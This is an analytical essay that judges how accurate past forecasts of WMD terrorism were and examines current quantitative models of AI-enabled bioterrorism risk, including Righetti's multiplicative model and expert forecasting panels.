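Forecasts also change as people repeat them. Allison's 2004 book predicted an attack on America, but by 2018 he remembered the forecast as covering the whole world. Lugar's survey asked experts about the risk of a nuclear attack anywhere, but one document that cites it presents their 29.2% average as the risk to the United States (quoted in an appendix to Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory 2024). The document then uses the experts' estimates to discuss how much to spend on defence.

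The bet between Rees and Pinker depended on the origin of Covid-19, which made far more than a million people ill within six months. If the virus escaped from a laboratory, Rees won. The science writer Matt Ridley expected Rees to have to pay, but thought this would probably be the wrong result. In June 2021, the two men were still discussing whether to name a winner (Rees, 2021). Either result would be weak evidence about terrorism, because Rees could win without anyone intending harm.

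### Scoring the Lugar survey

The Brier score is a common way to grade probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

The table applies this to the survey's median answers for ten years, first on a strict reading and then counting the Iraqi chlorine bombs as a major chemical attack.

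| Attack within ten years | Median forecast | Strict reading | Chlorine bombs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 20% | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Major biological attack | 20% | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Major chemical attack | 15% | 0.023 | 0.723 |
| Large dirty bomb | 40% | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Average | | 0.066 | 0.241 |

A sceptic who had answered 1% to every question would score 0.0001 on the strict reading and easily beat the experts. If the chlorine bombs are counted, the sceptic would score 0.245, slightly worse than the experts and hardly better than always answering 50%. Whether the experts look too alarmed therefore depends on how one classifies some truck bombs in Iraq. The strict reading is better, because Strack found that the chlorine made the bombs no deadlier.

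Even on the strict reading, the experts could have been right about the risk. If their medians were correct and the four risks were independent, there was a 33% chance that none of the attacks would happen in ten years. The same calculation for the four Metaculus questions gives a 39% chance of four "no" answers. Allison makes this argument in his own defence. A coin weighted to land heads 51% of the time lands tails 49% of the time, so a single tails is almost no evidence against that weighting.

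A second decade has now also passed without an attack. If Allison's estimate of 51% a decade was right, the chance of two decades without an attack was 24%, compared with 90% if the true risk was 5% a decade. The record therefore favours the lower figure by a little under four to one. That should move someone who started out undecided, but it would not convince someone with strong reasons to believe Allison. Garwin's forecast is much easier to reject, because if the risk had been 20% every year since 2007, the chance of 19 years without an attack would be about 1.4%.

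Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictive ability poor, which is too harsh on many of them. By the review's own calculations, if an expert was right to put the risk of an attack at about 15% in each five-year period, there was a 52% chance of no attack in 20 years, compared with 4% if the risk was 55%. As an illustration, the review also combined the survey's answers on nuclear attack with the years that had passed without one, which lowered the average five-year estimate only from 16.4% to 12.8%.

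The failed forecasts are not independent evidence, because they mostly cover the same quiet years and several come from the same people. Lugar also asked how many countries would newly acquire nuclear weapons within ten years, which is a better test because the answer is a number. The median answer was four, but only North Korea did. Of the 77 experts who answered, 69 said two or more, so about 90% guessed too high. The question was about countries rather than terrorists, but the answers suggest that the group tended to overestimate.

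### Why the forecasts ran high

One explanation is that forecasters treated declared interest as capability. In his 2008 article, Allison supported his estimate by citing Osama bin Laden's statement that acquiring WMD was a religious duty, an al-Qaeda spokesman's wish to kill four million Americans, and a former CIA director's conviction that bin Laden wanted a nuclear weapon. These are evidence of intent. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Bergen, 2026) describes similar evidence, a 2003 ruling in which a Saudi cleric gave religious approval for using WMD against American civilians.

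Harmouch (2026), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, rejects the idea that al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction was theoretical or exaggerated. American forces in Afghanistan found laboratories, plans to make mustard gas and nerve agents, and evidence of ties to Pakistani nuclear scientists. These finds are good evidence that the group tried to acquire such weapons, but according to Leitenberg, it never obtained a harmful strain of anthrax.

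Leitenberg found a similar gap in government risk assessments, which did not discuss who could make or obtain agents such as anthrax. They assumed a high-quality agent and modelled how it would spread under millions of variations in wind, humidity and other conditions. In 2003 Richard Danzig, who later led the interviews with Aum's members, proposed scenarios of attacks on several cities, which Leitenberg considers similarly exaggerated.

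By 2018 Allison had come to think that the main thing terrorists lacked was organisational capability. He thought their motives, means and opportunities had all increased since 2001. His view is close to Horowitz's argument about suicide bombing, and it implies that a forecast based mostly on motive will be too high.

Political incentives probably contributed to these forecasts too. Lugar had co-written the law that funded securing former Soviet weapons, and he wanted more attention for that work. He said that his survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found that most documents citing it ignored the caution. The commission's prediction led hundreds of news reports, according to the Cato Institute. Allison admitted that he might have "slipped from analysis to advocacy". This doesn't show that the forecasters were insincere, and Allison did bet his own money on his forecast.

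The 2001 attacks made further large attacks seem likely. Leitenberg thinks that apprehension in the years just afterwards "essentially fed on itself". Allison recalls that a bet at the time on the United States going 16 years without another attack killing more than 100 people could have got odds of 1,000 to one. So people were overestimating terrorism in general, including attacks with ordinary weapons. But some of the fear was older. Many experts expected other groups to copy Aum's 1995 attack, but about ten years later Bale and Ackerman had seen no significant increase.

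Surveys can also raise the estimates. In Lugar's results, 12.3% of the answers about attacks were between 50% and 59%, compared with 4.5% in the range just below and 3.7% in the range just above. Booker and colleagues infer that many experts answered 50%. People often say 50% when they mean they don't know, and for a rare event that answer raises the average a lot.

### Whether the warnings prevented the attacks

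Allison mainly replies that governments listened. Bin Laden lost his base in Afghanistan, and counterterrorism forces killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders. More than a dozen countries gave up all their weapons-usable nuclear material, and over 50 civilian research reactors shut down or switched to safer fuel. In December 1991 Dick Cheney, then US defense secretary, said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their nuclear weapons, as many as 250 could go astray. Allison credits American funding and cooperation with Russia for the return of all the tactical nuclear weapons held in other former Soviet states.

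Prevention plausibly explains the lack of nuclear terrorism, because states hold nearly all the material a bomb needs and can guard it. It explains less about chemical weapons, since the Islamic State made sulfur mustard and fired it in several attacks, yet few people died.

The reply is also hard to test. Both Allison and the commission made their forecasts conditional on governments not doing much more, but neither said how much action would cancel the prediction. An attack would have confirmed the forecast, and the absence of one could show that the warning had worked. They could have avoided this problem by giving two probabilities, one with the recommended measures and one without.

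Allison's 2018 article comes closer to a test of his forecast. It lists nine developments that had reduced the risk of nuclear terrorism and nine that had increased it, including the collapse of nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia after 2014. He judged that the odds of an attack were still better than even. No such attack occurred in the following years, even without that cooperation, which is weak evidence that the original risk was lower than he thought.

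Allison also argues that whether the chance is 51% or 15% matters little, because the consequences would be devastating and the precautions are cheap. That reasoning makes sense for guarding nuclear material, but it is a poor guide to expensive decisions such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Bergen regards as a product of the Bush administration's preoccupation with terrorists armed with WMD.

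### Bergen's case for worrying now

Peter Bergen, a journalist and terrorism specialist at the think tank New America, thinks the fear after 2001 of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction was hype but today's fear is justified. CTC Sentinel's *From the Editors* quotes him as saying that terrorists failed because "the barriers to entry were so high". Bergen expects AI and synthetic biology to lower those barriers for terrorists, who he notes are often well educated. He also finds the current warnings more credible because they come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians.

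The last argument is weak. AI executives may know more about their products than senators knew about al-Qaeda, but they also have an incentive to warn about a product's power, because the warning can help to sell it or shape regulation. Education is not a strong argument either, because Aum had trained scientists and still failed with biological weapons. Only Bergen's claim about barriers can be tested, and the results so far are mixed. In 2025, novices using AI did much better on written biology problems but showed no clear gain on the main measure in a laboratory.

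Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He argues that frightening stories about technology distracted the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s, and that warnings of an AI-driven "next 9/11" repeat the mistake. False alarms do harm, but it is hard to show how much those stories contributed to the failure to stop the 2001 attacks. The failure of earlier forecasts also does not show that the current ones are wrong. Most earlier forecasters had no measurements of what terrorists could do, whereas researchers can now measure how much AI helps a novice and repeat the test as the models improve.

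## Current forecasts of AI misuse and how they use the historical record

Forecasters can use measurements of how much AI helps novices, but they still depend on the historical record and expert judgement to estimate how many people would use that help to kill and how many of them the police would stop.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) combines the two kinds of evidence in a single calculation. Luca Righetti, who also worked on the Active Site trial, wrote the report for the AI policy research organisation GovAI. It covers only epidemics that a lone attacker starts deliberately and that kill more than 10,000 people. A "lone" attacker can be a group of up to five, as long as no state or terrorist organisation directs it. This scope excludes Aum Shinrikyo, which had too many people, and the 2001 anthrax letters, because anthrax doesn't spread from person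 to person.

### Six numbers multiplied together

Righetti starts with the number of people in the world who have the money to try making a virus, and divides them into people with laboratory doctorates in biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and others. He then estimates what share of each group could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and what share of those would also succeed in the real world, where they would have to work in secret. He also estimates the share who would try in a given year, defined as putting in at least a month of effort. The last two factors are the chance that a release causes an epidemic (20%) and the number of deaths if it does (2.5 million).

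The AI scenario assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who succeed in a three-month laboratory test by at least ten percentage points. It also assumes that AI helps them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory.

The table shows Righetti's central values. The rows for people able to succeed and for expected attacks are multiplied out from them.

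| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able to make the virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Of those, able to avoid being stopped | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People able to do both, without AI | 19,500 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| People able to do both, with AI | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 |
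| Would try in a given year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Expected attacks a year, without AI | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| Expected attacks a year, with AI | 0.0117 | 0.0343 | 0.0104 |

The three groups together would release a virus about once every 126 years without AI and about once every 18 years with it. One release in five would cause an epidemic, so the yearly risk of an epidemic would be 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. Righetti's published figures are 0.15% and 1.05%.

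The other totals match less well. The table gives 123,500 people able to carry out an attack without AI, while Righetti gives 89,000. It also implies about 4,000 expected deaths a year, twice his 2,000. His totals come from 100,000 simulated draws in which every factor varies within a range. The ranges are skewed by a few very high values, so the median result is lower than the product of the central values. The results also vary widely, with nine in ten falling between 0.02% and 1.4% a year without AI, and between 0.15% and 13% with it.

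One row of Righetti's summary tables is mislabeled. It describes the 26% as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but his discussion defines it as the share who succeed. If the label were right, 74% of graduates would succeed, the number of able people would be about 306,000, and people with doctorates would be easier to catch than novices. Righetti argues that they are harder to catch, because a biologist has more plausible reasons to do biology. The discussion also mentions raising the novices' success rate to 50%, although the tables use 26%.

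The 1% figure applies only if AI passes both thresholds and nobody adds safeguards in response. The only large laboratory trial so far, which used AI systems from mid-2025, found no gain on its main measure, and its tasks were easier than those in the test Righetti has in mind. Without AI, nearly three-quarters of the expected attacks come from people with doctorates, who make up 16% of those able to carry one out.

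### The share who try

Forecasts use the historical record for several of their estimates. Righetti, for example, bases his death toll on natural pandemics. He estimates the chance of not being stopped from comparisons that range from plots to kill an American president, of which two in 32 injured the target, to 23 elaborate heists, of which 18 succeeded. The record matters most for estimating the share of people who would try, because no experiment can measure that.

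START's database has 13 cases from 1993 to 2024 in which someone pursued a biological agent other than a toxin. About half of the people whose education is known had a degree. Spread over 30 years and about 21 million graduates, that is one graduate in 100 million a year. Rose Hadshar, a researcher who compiled case histories for Righetti, looked for groups that might have chosen a contagious agent if they could have made one. Aum was the only strong candidate. She put the expected number of such cases since 1970 at about 2.5, or about one in 450 million a year.

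Righetti also uses the rates of more common violence as an upper limit. About one American adult in 12 million commits a mass shooting in a given year, and he assumes that attempts to start an epidemic are at least ten times rarer.

Another comparison seems to contain a slip. Righetti guesses that such attempts may be about as common as plots against American presidents, which the main text puts at 32 per 400 million people a year, or about 0.1 per million. The appendix correctly divides the same 32 plots by the adult population over all the years since 1945 and gets one per 400 million, so the main text's figure is about 40 times too high. The slip may have raised the model's rate for graduates, 0.03 per million, which lies between the main text's 0.1 and the 0.01 from START's data. The appendix's best guess for an average person is one in a billion, 30 times lower than the model's rate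 for graduates.

At the model's rate of 0.03 attempts per million graduates per year, 20 million graduates would have made about 18 attempts in the past 30 years. START's data contain six or seven graduates who pursued a living biological agent of any kind, and most of those agents could not have caused an epidemic. The model therefore assumes that most attempts never became public. That may be right. In the United States, only about eight ricin incidents have become public this century, but some specialists told Righetti that they thought more than ten people a year intended to use the poison. Their view rests partly on private information, so outsiders can't check it.

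### What a tenfold change does

Righetti's 90% range for the share who try runs from a tenth of the central value to ten times that value, for both graduates and people with doctorates. The next table shows the effect of changing only this share.

| Share who would try | Yearly risk without AI | Yearly risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the model's rate | 0.016% | 0.11% |
| The model's rate | 0.16% | 1.1% |
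| Ten times the model's rate | 1.6% | 11% |
| One in a billion for everyone without a doctorate | 0.12% | 0.28% |

In the first three rows, AI multiplies the risk by seven. But the lowest estimate with AI is smaller than the middle estimate without it, so uncertainty about how many people want to start an epidemic changes the estimate more than AI does.

The last row uses the appendix's rate for everyone except people with doctorates, and doubles it in the AI scenario as Righetti does. AI then only slightly more than doubles the risk, because the number of able novices grows enormously but hardly any of them try. In this version, biologists account for most of the risk whether or not AI passes the thresholds.

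Part of the sevenfold rise comes from Righetti's assumption that twice as many novices would try if they knew that AI made success likelier. This is plausible, but no data support the size of the increase. Without it, the risk with AI would be about 0.7%, a little over four times the baseline. Righetti also warns that the factors interact. Raising graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% would alone leave expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the share who try to one in a million would alone leave them below 33,000, but doing both would push them above 100,000.

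### Asking panels of forecasters

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions) for their own values for each factor. Their median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% when AI passed the thresholds, which is close to his own estimate. They had already read a draft of his reasoning, and he accepts that this may have anchored their answers.

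Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed a larger panel for the Forecasting Research Institute. The 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters answered without seeing the model. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

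These figures measure something different from Righetti's, so they don't confirm his. The survey covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and its death threshold was ten times as high. Righetti also co-wrote the survey and used its answers in his model, so the two estimates aren't independent.

The experts thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their systems harder to misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

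Most of the panel did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey then implies a 1.5% risk for 2028, unless safeguards had improved. The institute later asked a second panel about the same year, using almost the same definition of an outbreak, and its median was again 0.3%. Either those forecasters expected safeguards to work, or they thought a high score on a written test raised the risk much less than the first panel did.

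The second panel, made up of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, also predicted the results of the Active Site trial. This gave the institute a rare chance to check forecasts about AI and biology against an outcome. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison.

| | With AI | Internet only |
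|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, whole panel | 27% | 12% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Share of novices who completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result. There were only 17 of them, so chance could explain some of the gap between the groups. Experts may also forget how long a technique took them to learn, which would make them poor judges of what novices can do.

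Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help people do laboratory work. A forecast of epidemic risk conditional on AI test scores depends on both test performance and practical help in the lab.

Three months after their first answers, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

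This is a small change for a result so far from what they had expected. One explanation is that their estimates never depended much on novices. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to suppose that a later trial found 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median risk estimate rose only about twofold. Similarly, in Righetti's model, a fivefold rise in graduates' laboratory success multiplies the risk by 1.8 if nothing else changes. In both cases, much of the risk comes from people who already have the skill, or from accidents.

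The forecasters now expect 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. The 2030 figure could easily be too low, because the forecasters badly misjudged the pace of progress on written tests.

Researchers are building similar models for other kinds of misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also breaks an attack into parts and has experts estimate how much AI changes each one. It uses a Delphi process, in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own, and it runs a second version with AI systems in place of the experts. The workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes promising results in which simulated experts of this kind gave answers close to those of real ones, but it lists checking the estimates against real outcomes as an unsolved problem. Agreement with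 human experts doesn't show that an estimate is accurate, because the humans can be wrong, as most of them were about the Active Site trial.

### Choosing the past cases

Forecasters disagree about which past events to count even when they are answering the same question. Williams describes a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which 169 people forecast catastrophic risks. Some thought a base rate for bioweapons should include only confirmed, successful use. Others wanted to add attempts, or cases in which someone would have used such a weapon if they could have got one. Most counted only events that would have made the answer to the question yes, which gave them a base rate of zero because no terrorist has ever caused mass deaths with a biological weapon.

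A 50-year record with no epidemic of this kind barely helps in choosing between the disputed estimates. The chance of such a record would be 93% if the annual risk were 0.15%, and 61% if it were 1%. Counting attempts gives forecasters more data, but the result then depends on how many attempts went unrecorded.

AI-assisted attacks also resemble two very different sets of past cases. The CBRN programmes suggest that interest turns into use rarely and slowly, especially for biological weapons, whereas drones and chatbots suggest that this happens much faster once a good product is on sale.

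A forecaster can use both sets of cases because they bear on different questions. Chatbots are products, so the record of earlier products is a good guide to whether violent people will use them. The CBRN record is the better guide to whether those people will ever have a contagious virus, which is not for sale. Boko Haram fits both patterns, since its factions reportedly used chatbots routinely but have no known mass-casualty weapons.

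This division works only as long as the weapon stays about as hard to make with AI as it was before. If AI could supply the missing skill, a weapon that has to be made would become more like one that can be bought, and the CBRN record would be out of date.

### Whether past failures still count

Zhang and colleagues argue that the historical record is out of date. They say the need for expertise used to keep untrained people away from dangerous experiments, and warn that a general-purpose AI system can now supply that expertise.

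Marshall and Juelich (2026), writing in War on the Rocks in November, object to how people use Aum as evidence. Law enforcement and security officials had told them that the cult's failure showed that the risk of bioterrorism was exaggerated, since no other terrorist organisation had been as well placed to succeed. Marshall and Juelich reply that the cult had biologists but perhaps not the knowledge the task required. Drawing on interviews by Danzig's team, they also argue that Aum's organisation kept its members from using what they did know. Future groups with AI might not repeat those mistakes.

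They are right that Aum's failure is one case with its own causes. Their argument about organisation is weaker, because a chatbot's honest opinion is of little use to a leader whose subordinates tell him only what he wants to hear. Al-Qaeda, which was organised very differently, also failed.

The Active Site trial suggests that by mid-2025 AI had not removed the skill barrier for novices working alone. Newer models may help them more, which is a reason to keep measuring but not to replace the historical record with a guess.

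The argument that motive still limits attacks is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how good AI becomes. Many forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought biological weapons had little strategic value. An attacker can't aim them, and guns, explosives and poisons are easier to get. A contagious disease may also kill the attacker's own supporters. Righetti points out that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards agents that don't spread from person to person, and that Covid-19 does not seem to have increased either group's interest in biological weapons.

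Lone attackers may be less restrained, since they have fewer allies to protect. Righetti lists doomsday believers, people who want humanity to die out, and some radical environmentalists as possible exceptions. These beliefs are much more common than violence motivated by them. Attack rates can also change quickly. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, so a base rate from a quiet decade could be several times too low for the next.

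Plotters' limited persistence also reduces the number of attacks. Righetti uses terrorist case histories, surveys, and studies of dieting and gym membership to estimate that about a third of the people willing to spend one month on an attack would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. By the surveyed experts' estimates, most of the graduates who succeeded without AI would need at least a year. AI would therefore have to make the work much faster, as well as easier, before it helped the typical plotter. Righetti's estimates are consistent with Ackerman, Bale and colleagues' finding that chemical and biological perpetrators were involved for only a short time.

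### Ordinary attacks and mass-casualty attacks

Warnings about AI and terrorism often group a stabbing planned with a chatbot together with an engineered epidemic. Forecasts of the two rely on different evidence, and only one of the two types of forecast can be checked soon.

For shootings, bombings and drone strikes, there are many past cases, the attackers already know how to do much of what they attempt, and AI helps them only a little. CSIS, for example, expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent. ICCT's list of plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America averages about six a year. If nothing changed, anything from two to ten plots in the following year would be unsurprising. A much higher number would be evidence that more plotters were using AI, but not that AI was helping them.

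Mass-casualty forecasts have almost no past cases to draw on. Righetti estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI, more than 100 times the yearly average in START's CBRN data, and nearly all of them come from an event that has never happened. He estimates that smaller biological attacks could produce a comparable toll only if more than ten a year each killed over 100 people. Accuracy in forecasting ordinary attacks is therefore no evidence of accuracy in forecasting epidemics.

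In a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, 272 researchers put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 at 12%, according to InternetUA's *Axios назвало найбільший страх розробників ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of an Axios story. That is nearly 3% a year, around ten times the Forecasting Research Institute's figure. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the study defined a catastrophe as either more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in economic damage, and a large cyberattack could cause that much damage without killing anyone.

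The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack involving AI may happen. It words them so that events could prove them wrong, which most older forecasts of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction did not do. However, the predictions can't be scored until such an attack happens.

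It would take more than 300 years without an epidemic to favour an annual risk of 0.15% over one of 1.05% by twenty to one, so Righetti's numbers are easier to test by checking each factor separately. Laboratory trials can measure how many novices succeed, and arrests give some information about how many people try. In his AI scenario, science graduates alone would make about 1.2 attempts a year, nearly all of which would fail. If AI passes the thresholds and police in many countries find no one making such attempts for several years, the assumed share who try is probably too high.
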